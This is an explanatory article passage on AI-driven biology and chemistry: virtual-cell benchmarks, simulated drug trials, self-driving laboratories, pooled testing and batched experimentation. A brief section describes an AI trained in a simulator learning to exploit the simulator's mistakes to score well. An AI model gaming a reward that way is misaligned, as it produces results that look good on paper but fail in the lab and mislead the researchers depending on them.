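If a gene's activity is normally 5 on a logarithmic scale, rises to 6 when A is boosted and to 7 when B is boosted, adding the two increases predicts 8 when both are boosted. Every model had a larger error than this sum, even though the sum uses no data on pairs.

By design, the sum of two genes' separate effects misses the cases in which altering both has a different effect, which were about 4% of the possible interactions. A simulator would be most useful for finding these cases, but none of the models found them better than a baseline that always predicts no change. For single genes that were not altered in the training experiments, no model consistently made better predictions than the average result of those experiments.

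Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check the code, so careless use probably doesn't explain the results. The study used only four datasets, all from cancer cells. A simple linear model trained on gene-altering experiments in a different type of cell consistently beat all the other approaches. Training on undisturbed cells gave only a small benefit.

In *VCBench*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including three simple ones for reference, and found that the newer, complex models still did not consistently outperform the simple ones. High scores could also be misleading. On cells from unfamiliar donors, every model's predictions had a correlation above 0.9 with the real changes, yet the models identified only about 17 of the 50 most affected genes. A team looking for a drug target needs to know those genes more than it needs a high correlation.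 For unfamiliar drugs, two models correctly predicted the direction of about 81% of the significant changes, but the changes they predicted were less than a third as large as the real ones.

*The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) likewise finds that changing the score can reverse the ranking of models on unfamiliar compounds. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* considers the question open because some recent benchmarks use scores on which the large models do better. It recommends choosing the score based on how the predictions will be used.

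The Arc Institute, a US research organisation, runs an annual contest for virtual cells. *PRiMeFlow* (2026) reports that teams in the 2025 contest received the results of altering 150 genes in human stem cells and ultimately had to predict the results for 100 hidden ones. More than 1,200 teams took part. One of them, the company Turbine, reports in *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) that a statistical method from 1970 led the contest for a while and finished 15th.

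The 2026 contest was harder because models had to predict the effects of turning down genes in six cell types for which they had no data on altered cells, and Arc supplied no training set (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines, won and credited its Billion Cell Atlas, a huge collection of cell data (Illumina, 2026). The top seven teams all drew on real experiments (DeepTech, *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案*, 2026). Better virtual cells still seem to require a lot of laboratory work, although many teams can reuse the same data.

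### Patients and trials

A simulated trial replaces volunteers with virtual patients who meet the trial's entry rules. Software predicts what would happen to each one with and without the drug, then compares the averages. Researchers can then try another dose or a different group of patients.

The company QuantHealth builds its virtual patients from insurance claims and health records, according to R&D World. Researchers at Weill Cornell Medicine also use real patient data in EmulatRx, a system for testing and refining trial plans (GMJ News, *Multi-agent AI system accelerates clinical trial design using real-world patient data*, 2026). Both systems have the problem with hospital records described earlier. A new drug also has no patient records, so modelers have to infer its effects from biology and from similar drugs.

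BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up, uses DNA sequences to simulate people who meet a trial's entry rules. Beasley (2026), in *AI companies run virtual human drug trials*, reported for Reuters that in July the company simulated the trial of del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy, and predicted an insignificant benefit. Novartis's chief executive had predicted peak sales of $5 billion a year, but the real trial missed its goal in September.

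The company had shared this and other forecasts with Reuters before the results were known, and five of the first six were correct. It wrongly forecast that pelacarsen, another Novartis drug, would prevent heart attacks and strokes. The drug lowers a cholesterol carrier in the blood but did not prevent them.

Five correct predictions out of six is weak evidence of skill. Coin flips would do at least this well about 11% of the time (7 of 64 possible outcomes). Someone who predicted failure for every drug would have got three right, or four if the weak benefit of AstraZeneca and Ionis's drug Wainua counts as a failure.

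BioinvestGPT had also predicted that litifilimab, a Biogen drug, would fail in two trials in systemic lupus. Both trials missed their goals in December, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Litifilimab Meets Primary End Point in CLE, Misses in SLE*. Because the trials were identical, it is fairer to count them as one forecast. That makes the record six out of seven, and guessing by coin flip would do at least as well about 6% of the time.

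The lupus result supports the forecast more than it supports the company's explanation that the drug was poorly suited to these patients. Patients on the drug did better than those on placebo, but not by enough to rule out chance. Biogen noted that the placebo groups had responded more often than in an earlier trial. A simulator that predicts the drug's effect perfectly could still get the trial's result wrong if its prediction for the placebo group is inaccurate.

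BioinvestGPT says that more than 90% of its simulations have been right, according to Puls Biznesu's *Kasandryczne prognozy dla AstraZeneki i Novo Nordisku. AI przewiduje niepowodzenie badań* (2026). It has published forecasts for ten more trials, which will be a better test. Someone guessing by coin flip would get at least nine of the ten right only about 1% of the time.

Drug companies disagree about how much to trust such forecasts. Takeda's research chief, Andy Plump, told Beasley that AI is not close to making definitive predictions. Biogen's Diana Gallagher pointed out that regulators have approved only two biologic drugs for lupus, so an algorithm trained on past trials might just learn to predict failure. QuantHealth's Francisco Beca expects human trials to remain necessary, but thinks it may soon be unethical to put patients through a trial that will probably fail.

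### A simulator as a filter

Even an imperfect simulator can save a lot of testing. Suppose a team has 10,000 compounds, of which 1% work. The simulator passes 80% of the compounds that work (its sensitivity) and rejects 95% of those that don't (its specificity).

| | Good compounds | Bad compounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Rejected | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |

The team now has to test 575 compounds, 94% fewer than before. Only 80 of them, about 14%, are good, because the team started with 99 times as many bad compounds as good ones. The team has also thrown away 20 good compounds without knowing it.

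How much time this saves depends on how many compounds the laboratory can test at once. If a mouse experiment takes six weeks and the animal house has room to test 100 compounds at a time, testing all 10,000 would take 100 batches and more than 11 years. Testing 575 would take six batches, or 36 weeks. A laboratory with room to test all 10,000 at once would save money and animals but no time, since it would wait six weeks either way.

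A second simulator of the same accuracy would leave 64 good compounds and about 25 bad ones, raising the share of good ones to 72%, if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. That assumption is generous, because in the tests by Tu and colleagues described earlier, the AI models' rankings agreed more with one another than with the measurements.

### Practising inside a simulator

A simulator can also give an AI practice at choosing experiments. Duan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab*, built a simulated laboratory called SciGym from 350 published mathematical models of biological processes. Each model contains a set of substances and the reactions between them. In a simple example, an enzyme E attaches to a substance S and turns it into a product P:

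E + S ⇌ ES → E + P

The product appears at a rate proportional to the amount of ES, the enzyme with S attached. Equations like this let a computer calculate how every concentration changes over time.

SciGym hides the reactions and replaces the substances' names with random codes so that an AI can't recognise a published model. The AI chooses the starting amounts, receives the resulting concentrations and writes code to analyse them. For example, it might double the amount of S and check whether P appears faster. It can then plan another experiment, and has up to 20 turns before it must propose the hidden reactions. Because the experiments are simulated, it doesn't have to wait for cells to grow between rounds.

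Duan and colleagues tested six language models, all now long out of date, on the 137 smallest systems. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recovered 32% of the reactions on average, and 17% when it also had to name the substances that alter each reaction's speed. The models did worse on more complex systems. The reactions they proposed often fitted the experiments they had run but did not fit experiments with different starting amounts.

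SciGym is easier than real biology in some ways. An AI can see the concentration of every substance, which biologists rarely can, and it can experiment only by changing the starting amounts. An AI trained on SciGym could get good at planning a series of experiments but learn nothing about contaminated samples or missing measurements.

A more serious problem is that training inside a simulator rewards an AI for exploiting the simulator's mistakes. Suppose a simulator scores protein designs, and its random errors vary as much as the designs' true quality does. If both follow a bell curve, half of a high-scoring design's apparent advantage is error, on average. The best-scoring of 1,000 designs would appear about 4.6 standard deviations better than average but would really be about 2.3 better. With a million designs, the figures would be 6.9 and 3.4. Searching more designs still finds better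 proteins, but their laboratory results fall further short of their scores.

Real simulators can fail much worse than this, because their errors are systematic. A simulator may greatly overrate a protein unlike anything in its training data. Reinforcement learning then makes the AI propose similar designs more often, which moves it further into the region where the simulator is least reliable.

People exploit flawed scores too. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports that some entrants in Arc's 2025 contest found they could multiply their scores by transforming their data in ways unrelated to biology. Random data transformed this way sometimes scored higher than the best models.

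Real experiments can correct such errors if trainers run them regularly. In the protein example, the AI might practise on the simulator for a day, and then the laboratory might make 90 of its top-scoring designs and a few random ones. If the top-scoring designs clump together and are useless, the trainers add those results to the simulator's training data. The retrained simulator gives clumping proteins low scores, so the AI has to find another way to score well. The next batch tests whether the new designs are really better or exploit a different mistake in the simulator.

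A simulator can be corrected only as fast as experiments produce results. A laboratory with week-long protein rounds could correct its simulator about 50 times a year, and one with six-week mouse studies eight or nine times. For simulated patients, the wait for a correction can last years. Novartis had already finished a late-stage trial of pelacarsen when BioinvestGPT worked out that it had ignored inherited differences in the size of the drug's target.

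## How much do automated laboratories speed up research?

Correcting a simulator requires real experiments, which a self-driving laboratory can run with little human help. Software chooses each experiment, machines carry it out, and the result goes straight back to the software. This can save time because the laboratory handles samples faster and works through the night, and because it may need fewer experiments to reach its goal.

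### How the software chooses an experiment

Almost all self-driving laboratories use Bayesian optimisation. Their software fits a statistical model to the results so far, then uses a scoring rule to pick the next experiment (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026, *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*).

Suppose chemists want to find the temperature that gives the highest yield from a reaction, and can run it at 40, 60, 80, 100 or 120 °C. They have already tried 40 °C, which yielded 30%, and 120 °C, which yielded 50%. The model assumes that similar temperatures give similar yields. It predicts a yield for each untested temperature, along with an uncertainty that is larger further from the existing measurements. A simple scoring rule is:

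score = predicted yield + 2 × uncertainty

| Temperature | Round 1 prediction | Round 1 score | Round 2 prediction | Round 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 33 ± 12 | 57 | 52 ± 5 | 62 |
| 80 °C | 40 ± 16 | 72 | Measured: 70 | |
| 100 °C | 47 ± 12 | 71 | 66 ± 5 | 76 |

In the first round, 100 °C has the highest predicted yield, but 80 °C gets a slightly higher score because its prediction is less certain. The laboratory runs the reaction at 80 °C and gets 70%. When the software refits the model, the predictions for 60 and 100 °C both rise and become more certain. The laboratory therefore runs the second round at 100 °C, which might yield 74%.

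With only five temperatures, the chemists could have tried them all. The method is more useful when a recipe also has a concentration, a catalyst and a reaction time to set, because there can then be many thousands of combinations.

### Six times fewer experiments than what?

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, reviewed how much these methods save, using two measures:

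acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needs to reach a target / experiments the new method needs

enhancement factor = best result from the new method / best result from the reference method, after the same number of experiments

If random choice takes 60 experiments to reach a 90% yield and Bayesian optimisation takes 10, the acceleration factor is 6. If the best random recipe after 10 experiments yields 75%, the enhancement factor at that point is 1.2. The enhancement factor depends heavily on the problem. If a typical recipe yields 60% and the best possible one yields 90%, no algorithm can achieve an enhancement factor above 1.5.

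Acceleration factors in the review ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, and tended to be higher for experiments with more variables. The enhancement factor usually peaked after 10–20 experiments per variable, or 40–80 experiments for a recipe with four variables, and then fell as random choice gradually caught up.

Acceleration factors are most often measured against random choice, which can be very inefficient. If 1% of recipes are good enough, a random search needs 69 experiments for an even chance of finding one, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. An acceleration factor of 6 would reduce that to about 12, but an experienced chemist might also need fewer than 69.

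The review lists 33 acceleration factors. The 19 that use random choice as the reference have a median of 5, and most of the others use evenly spread experiments or another algorithm. Only two comparisons involve people, both with a factor of 1.3, and one of these compares people with random choice. Only 7 of the 33 factors come from physical experiments run with both of the methods being compared. The rest come from replaying old results or from computer models.

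Adesiji and colleagues also describe how Shields and colleagues compared an optimiser with 50 expert chemists on a reaction with ten variables. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the optimiser was ahead on average. Within 50 experiments, it found the best recipe, which none of the chemists found. The CRISPR screens described earlier showed a similar pattern. This is discouraging for slow research, because a team whose experiments each take a year may never run fifteen of them.

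### Fewer experiments can take longer

Choosing experiments well doesn't shorten any of them, and it can lengthen the whole search when each choice depends on the previous result. Suppose a team wants a longer-lasting battery, and each test takes the 5½ months needed to charge and discharge a battery 1,000 times. If Bayesian optimisation needs ten tests, one after another, the search takes more than four and a half years. A laboratory with room for 60 batteries could test 60 random designs at once and finish in 5½ months. Bayesian optimisation would use 50 fewer batteries but take about four years longer, unless the team could stop tests early, which a later section discusses.

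An algorithm that chooses experiments saves time when they must run one at a time. With one reactor and a one-hour reaction, running ten well-chosen experiments instead of 60 random ones cuts the total time from 60 hours to ten.

Scientific American reports that the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, now works through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Most of that gain must come from higher throughput and less idle time, since robots can't shorten the time a powder needs to bake.

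### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The A-Lab makes inorganic powders, including materials for batteries. Robots mix the ingredients, heat them and X-ray the product. Each crystal scatters X-rays in a characteristic pattern, so software can check whether the recipe worked by comparing the product's pattern with the one predicted for the target compound.

The abstract of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reports that the A-Lab made 41 "novel compounds" out of 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%.

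Other researchers doubted that the compounds were new and that the X-ray patterns identified them unambiguously. Different compounds can produce very similar patterns. For example, a crystal in which two metals alternate regularly can be hard to tell from one in which the same metals are mixed at random. If chemists already know the mixed version, software that mistakes it for the regular one will report a known compound as new.

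More than two years later, in *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) explained that they had meant the materials were new to the A-Lab's prediction software, "not necessarily new to science". They replaced "novel" with "inorganic" in the paper's title. They also re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. They dropped one further compound because it had been included in the training data by mistake. Independent reviewers checked the new analysis.

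The A-Lab had therefore identified most of its products correctly, but the correction doesn't give the number of the 36 that were new to science, so the speed at which the lab discovers new materials is unknown. The robots made the powders in 17 days, but people took more than two years to settle what the results meant. Even a small share of doubtful identifications matters in a self-driving laboratory, because the software uses each conclusion to plan further experiments.

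### Google's DNA binders and a false success

*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, October 2026) describes a Google project in which AI agents designed molecules, received the laboratory results and revised their designs. The team chose aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and attach to a protein, largely because they are quick to test. Testing a new protein takes three to six weeks per round because cells have to produce it first. An aptamer is itself a piece of DNA, so the team could order about 1,000 designs at once and have results in about ten days, at roughly $3 per design.

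The laboratory tested the designs by fixing the target protein to magnetic beads, mixing in the DNA, pulling the beads out with a magnet and sequencing the strands that came with them. The agents worked on two targets, the blood-clotting protein thrombin and the muscle protein myoglobin. The table shows the share of new designs that bound their target, corrected for DNA that sticks to the beads themselves.

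| Target | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombin | 0% | 26.0% | 42.1% |
| Myoglobin | 10.2% | 3.7% | 33.5% |

The first thrombin designs failed because the fixed ends of each strand, which the laboratory needs for copying and sequencing, paired with the part meant to bind thrombin. The agents then modelled whole strands and added sections to hold the binding part in shape.

The myoglobin results were more misleading. Before the correction for sticky DNA, the share of strands whose abundance the target had at least doubled rose from 6.5% in the first round to 12.4% in the second. But the second round also tested the designs against other proteins, and of the 89 strands that bound myoglobin in this comparison, 72 also bound something else. Almost all of these were G-quadruplexes, compact four-stranded folds that stick to many surfaces, and the agents had been designing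 a lot of them.

An agent identified the problem from the sequencing data without human help. In the third round, the agents switched mostly to other shapes, and the share of binders specific to myoglobin rose from 19% to 72%. The mistake used up one round of about ten days. Without the controls, the agents would have had good reason to make more G-quadruplexes, and faster rounds would only have produced more useless designs.

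The project shows that AI agents can learn from several rounds of real results, something Zitnik describes as still "often anecdotal" in biomedicine. It is weaker evidence that they find good molecules faster than experts do, because the researchers compared the agents' designs with random DNA, none of which bound. Of the eight thrombin designs the researchers tested individually, the four strongest were improved versions of published aptamers, and the four entirely new ones bound much more weakly or hardly at all.

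People also still did a lot of the work. The agents proposed changes to the salt solution, the washing and the incubation time, but the researchers kept the solution the same throughout. One proposal was to have robots wash the beads, which suggests that people did at least some of the washing by hand. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) reports that Google still considers its automated laboratory a research prototype, in which scientists review the DNA sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robots.

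Google is also working to make the robots more reliable. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes VERID, software that keeps an up-to-date virtual copy of the laboratory. According to 张, VERID tracks the robot arm, the liquid in each well and the supply of pipette tips. Before sending the robot an instruction, VERID checks for problems such as a collision or an attempt to draw liquid from an empty well. The published tests so far cover basic operations such as moving, mixing and incubating liquids.

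### A yeast laboratory that forms hypotheses

Bayesian optimisation looks for the best recipe but doesn't explain why it works. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that instead tests hypotheses about yeast. A program searched a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast for patterns, combined these patterns with measurements of the chemicals inside yeast cells, and produced 1,933 hypotheses. One was that a certain amino acid makes yeast more sensitive to caffeine.

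A language model then designed an experiment for each chosen hypothesis, including a control with a different amino acid. Robots prepared the plates, grew the yeast for 20 hours while measuring its growth, and processed the cells for chemical analysis.

Three of the nine hypotheses correctly predicted the effect on growth and held up against the control. Only one of the three, that arginine makes caffeine more harmful, was also right that the added compound would build up inside the cells. The system derived another of the three from the results of an earlier experiment, so it completed a second round, but only once. It checked one of the nine against data it already had and found no support, so it did not need to run an experiment.

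People prepared the stock solutions, occasionally moved plates, transferred data between unconnected machines, and checked each plan for safety. Brunnsåker and colleagues think that better robots and software could take over most of this work. Two of the researchers expect such systems to assist scientists for now rather than replace them, according to the university's announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026).

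### What robots do not shorten

The yeast needed 20 hours however quickly the robots worked. If the rest of the round took a person ten hours and robots one hour, automation would shorten the whole round from 30 hours to 21.

Robots also depend on supplies. The ten-day aptamer round includes the time a supplier takes to make and deliver the DNA, and the A-Lab stops when it runs out of an ingredient.

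The A-Lab also stops when a rack jams or a sample spills. According to Scientific American, the laboratory then alerts a graduate student, who can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem. Some faults are harder to notice because the robot keeps going. *AEGIS* (Setty, 2026) proposes monitoring low-cost robots for partly dispensed liquid, air bubbles and missing pipette tips. If nobody notices such a fault, the software may treat a failed transfer as evidence that the molecule doesn't work.

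Procedures that are new to a laboratory are another obstacle. Lee and colleagues note that the first generation of self-driving laboratories mostly worked within narrow fields. AutoLabs turns a scientist's request into instructions for a robot. R&D World reports that its instructions loaded successfully for four of five test experiments, with occasional problems on the fifth, but that the physical robot could fully carry out only two.

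Newer equipment is more flexible. Ginkgo Bioworks builds robotic carts that its customers can rearrange and program in plain language. At a demonstration in February 2026, it asked conference visitors to suggest experiments, and dozens were running by that afternoon. The carts can operate more than 100 pieces of equipment, but an experiment that needs any other instrument has to wait until someone connects the instrument or does the work by hand.

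## How far can parallel experiments replace sequential ones?

A laboratory that can't shorten an experiment may still need fewer rounds if it runs more experiments at once. Suppose a team has 1,024 compounds, knows that exactly one of them kills a certain bacterium, and can test mixtures of compounds. It could test half of the compounds together, then repeat the process with whichever half contains the active one. This takes ten tests, and each depends on the result of the one before. If a test takes a week, the search takes ten weeks.

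The team can get the same answer in one week by running ten tests at once. It numbers the compounds from 0 to 1,023 and writes each number in binary, as ten digits that are each 0 or 1. The first pool contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second pool every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. With eight compounds, three pools are enough:

| Pool | Compounds in the pool | Result if compound 5 is active |
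|---|---|---|
| First digit is 1 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | Positive (1) |
| Second digit is 1 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | Negative (0) |
| Third digit is 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | Positive (1) |

The results read 101, which is 5 in binary. Ten yes-or-no tests have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of results, so no method can guarantee finding one compound among 1,024 with fewer than ten tests, even if the team waits for each result before choosing the next test.

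*Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) traces pooling to 1943, when Robert Dorfman proposed mixing soldiers' blood samples to screen for syphilis. The binary method works only if exactly one compound is active and no test gives a false result. If compounds 1 and 4 are both active, the three pools above also give 101, and the team wrongly picks compound 5.

Finding several active compounds in one round takes more tests. Suppose 100 compounds in a million are active. By the same counting argument, any method that always finds them needs at least about 1,470 tests, and testing in sequence can get fairly close to that. According to a formula from Aldridge and colleagues, a one-round design needs more than 8,800 tests to ensure that every inactive compound appears in at least one negative pool. If the team accepts a small chance of error, one round can come close to the minimum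 in large collections where active compounds are rare. *Optimal group testing* (2019) proves that two rounds are enough when active compounds are more common.

### Pools in real laboratories

In *A General Group Testing Strategy for Discovering Chemical Cooperativity*, Pflüger, Katzenburg and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of substances that dim a glowing compound only when combined. They covered all 4,950 pairs of 100 substances with 159 pools of ten substances each, and 25 pools tested positive.

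They then compared two ways of finding the active pairs. Splitting each positive pool into eight overlapping subsets and testing these together is sure to work only if the pool contains just one active pair. Some contained more, so the chemists needed extra tests, for a total of 504. Splitting the pools step by step took only 393 tests, but at least six rounds. Using more rounds to save tests makes sense when each measurement is quick. If each test took six weeks, a laboratory with enough room would do better to test all 4,950 pairs at once.

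Noise makes pooling much less efficient. Smucker, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Analysis Strategies for Pooling in High Throughput Screening*, searched for a new type of antibiotic with eight compounds in each well. When they tested 640 compounds in 320 wells, with each compound in four wells, their analysis found a known active drug they had added as a check. With 960 or 1,280 compounds in the same number of wells, it missed the drug. Ten error-free tests could have found one active compound among 640, so the real screen used 32 times as many. The team has since screened 10,240 compounds without confirming a hit, though it expected only about one in 100,000 to work.

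### Every human gene in one culture

Pooling works far better when each item carries its own label. In a pooled genetic screen, researchers alter different genes in different cells and grow all the cells together. They order a mixture of DNA sequences encoding guides, which direct gene-editing machinery to particular genes, and use viruses to deliver them to the cells. *Pooled genetic screens with image‐based profiling* describes a typical screen as targeting about 20,000 human genes with four guides each, or 80,000 in all.

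The guide's sequence stays in the cell and serves as the label. To find genes that help cells survive a drug, researchers can treat the culture, let it grow and count the guides. If the guides for one gene have become rare, cells without that gene probably died or grew slowly. Because all the cells share a culture, differences between dishes can't distort the comparison.

If the cells need ten doublings to show a clear difference, growth takes 5–10 days at the rates given earlier for mammalian cells. That time is the same whether the experiment tests one gene or 20,000 at once. Testing 20,000 genes one after another, at five days each, would take more than 270 years.

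But the culture must contain enough cells to measure each guide reliably. At 500 cells per guide, 80,000 guides need 40 million cells. Twenty thousand genes form about 200 million pairs, so testing every pair at that coverage would take 100 billion cells, even with only one guide combination per pair. A team would more likely screen single genes first and use the results to choose pairs, which adds a round of experiments.

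### How many rounds does it take to choose the best option?

Statisticians have studied how much a team loses by learning in a few large batches. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, consider doctors who must treat T patients with one of two treatments and don't know which is better. The loss, called regret, is the total benefit that patients miss because some get the worse treatment. With M rounds, the best achievable loss in the worst case grows roughly as:

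loss ≈ T^(1 / (2 − 2^(1−M)))

For 10,000 patients, this gives:

| Rounds | Approximate loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 464 |
| 3 | 193 |
| 4 | 136 |
| 5 | 116 |
| 10,000 (one patient at a time) | 100 |

The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so the figures are only a rough comparison. Still, most of the benefit of learning comes from the second and third rounds. The number of rounds needed to get close to one-at-a-time learning grows like log log T, where T is the number of patients. In base 2, log log T is about 3.7 for 10,000 patients and 4.7 for 100 million.

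*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to any fixed number of options and derives suitable batch sizes. For three rounds and 10,000 patients, the doctors would divide the first 193 patients equally between the two treatments. If one treatment is clearly better, everyone else gets it. Otherwise the doctors divide the next 2,490 patients the same way, then give the remaining 7,317 whichever treatment has done better. A large difference shows up in the first batch, before many patients have had the worse treatment, while a small difference takes longer to detect but does less harm to each patient who gets the worse treatment.

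Gao and colleagues prove that choosing later batch sizes in response to earlier results barely helps. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for smooth functions, such as a yield that changes gradually with temperature. Meeting a stricter standard, which requires smaller losses when one option is clearly better, takes more rounds. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives a method that meets this standard in a number of rounds that grows like log T. For 10,000 patients, log T is about 13 in base 2.

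A delay can also matter less if doctors keep treating patients while they wait. Suppose a clinic treats one patient a day and each result takes 180 days, so that about 180 results are pending at any time. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that when each treatment has a fixed average benefit, the delay adds at most about 180 patients to the number who get the worse treatment. This limit is the same whether the clinic treats 1,000 patients or 100,000.

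The guarantee is much weaker if the benefits can change in any way, for example because a virus evolves. For a typical learning method, a 180-day delay then multiplies the guaranteed limit on the loss by about 13. Joulani and colleagues also assume that the delay doesn't depend on the result. A survival study breaks this assumption, because early deaths are observed sooner than long survival.

These theorems measure losses per patient, and the first result still takes just as long to arrive. A clinic that treats only 100 patients in total will have treated them all before it learns anything. The theorems also assume a fixed list of options that is short compared with the number of trials, T. With K options, even one-at-a-time learning has a worst-case loss of about √(KT). When each mistake adds at most one unit of loss, the total can't exceed T anyway, so this bound is useless if K is larger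 than T.

The theory therefore only partly resolves the concern raised by the earlier example, in which trainers could update a model just ten times. Ten rounds can be plenty for choosing among known options, but a model that designs experiments can usually choose from far more designs than it can test.

### Why some experiments have to wait for others

Proteins are built from 20 standard amino acids, so varying four positions in a protein gives 20⁴ = 160,000 possible variants. A very large screen could test them all in one round. Varying ten positions gives about 10¹³ variants, which would take about 28,000 years to test at a million a day.

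The team could instead test the 190 possible single changes, keep the best, and then test the 171 changes at the other nine positions on top of it. After ten rounds, it would have changed every position and tested only 1,045 variants. The software described in the previous section can often select better variants to test, but it also needs results from earlier rounds.

The number of rounds the team needs depends on how the positions interact. If each change has the same effect whatever the other positions contain, the team can work out the best combination from the first 190 results. If a change that helps the original protein might harm the improved one, the team has to retest it in the improved protein. The step-by-step search can also miss the best combination, because two changes may help only when made together.

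A team can sometimes avoid waiting for results by running every possible follow-up experiment at the start. Suppose each of the five rounds in the mouse project has two possible outcomes, each calling for a different next experiment. Running every branch at once takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 experiments and six weeks, instead of five experiments and thirty weeks. With ten possible outcomes per round, it would take 11,111 experiments. This approach works only if the later experiments don't need material from the earlier ones.

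Researchers can't prepare a follow-up experiment for a result they haven't imagined. Pflüger and colleagues had to find their 15 active pairs before they could ask what each pair was doing. One pair reacted, which led the chemists to a stable new reagent for attaching a fluorine-containing group that is useful in drugs. Testing more pools in the first round might have revealed more pairs, but it wouldn't have identified the reagent, because the test measured only how much the light dimmed. Similarly, the researchers studying the Minnesota grassland had no reversal to explain until after the twelfth year.

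### Six rounds and 36,000 mixtures

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks ran a few rounds of experiments in very large batches to find a way to make a glowing test protein cheaply in cell extract, without living cells. OpenAI's GPT-5 model chose the mixtures of ingredients, and Ginkgo's robots tested them. Twenty ingredients at three concentrations each would give about 3.5 billion mixtures, far too many to test them all.

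OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. The project's technical paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, puts the cost at $422 per gram, down from the previous record of $698. It reports 29,527 mixtures tested on 480 plates in the six main rounds.

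| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 worked without examples or earlier results |
| 2 | 32 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | Extra ingredients, many of them suggested by GPT-5 |
| 4 | 48 | Internet access, analysis tools, the previous record's recipe, better DNA and cell extract |
| 5 | 62 | Results from round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | A new way of selecting GPT-5's designs |

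The whole campaign took six rounds and six months. OpenAI says that GPT-5 needed three rounds and two months to set the record, counting only from the fourth round, when it received the tools and papers. GPT-5 first beat the previous record for this type of plate in that round.

The mixtures usually incubated for 20 hours, so six rounds needed about five days of incubation if each round's plates incubated at the same time. GPT-5 took about an hour per cycle to analyse the results and propose new experiments, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Most of the six months was therefore spent on other work, such as running hundreds of plates, obtaining new ingredients and improving the process.

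Running all 480 plates in a single round would probably have produced a lot of poor-quality data. In the first round, repeat measurements of the same mixture varied by more than 40%, which GPT-5 pointed out in its notes. Ginkgo's staff then changed some of the stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, which reduced the typical variation to 17%.

It is less clear how much GPT-5 gained from seeing its own results. The companies didn't compare the six rounds with a single round that had the same tools, materials and number of plates, and the biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when several things changed at once. Michael Jewett, the previous record holder, calls the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own (Buntz, 2026, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*). GPT-5 had suggested one of Jewett's main cost savings before it saw his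 paper, so it wasn't simply copying.

The recipe may also need further rounds of experiments for other proteins. Smith and colleagues tested one of the new mixtures on twelve, and it made nine in detectable amounts but only six in amounts large enough to see with a standard laboratory stain.

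## Can early measurements stand in for the final outcome?

In the earlier battery example, ten tests of 1,000 charges each, run one after another, took more than four and a half years. If the team could predict a battery's life from its first 100 charges, all ten tests would take five and a half months. The 100-charge measurement would be a proxy, a quicker or cheaper measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters.

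### Predicting when a battery will fail

Early in a battery's life, how much charge it holds is a nearly useless proxy for how long it will last, though it is the most obvious one. In *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation*, Severson, Attia and colleagues (2019) ran 124 commercial lithium-ion batteries of the same model until their capacity fell to 80% of its rated value. This took between 150 and 2,300 cycles, depending largely on how fast the researchers charged them. After 100 cycles, 81% of the batteries held slightly more charge than at the start.

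The voltage was much more informative. It falls as a battery discharges, so researchers can plot how much charge the battery has delivered by the time it reaches each voltage. Severson and colleagues subtracted the curve for cycle 10 from the curve for cycle 100 and measured how uneven the difference was. Their simplest model uses only this number:

log(cycle life) = a + b × log(variance of the difference between the curves)

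The constants a and b are estimated from batteries that have already failed, and b is negative, so a more uneven change predicts a shorter life. The researchers think this works because these batteries contain more graphite than they need. Losing some graphite changes the voltage but doesn't reduce capacity at first. Eventually too little graphite is left to absorb all the lithium. The excess lithium coats the graphite as metal, and capacity drops quickly.

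The best models had an average error of 9.1%, whereas guessing the average life every time would have been wrong by 30% or more.

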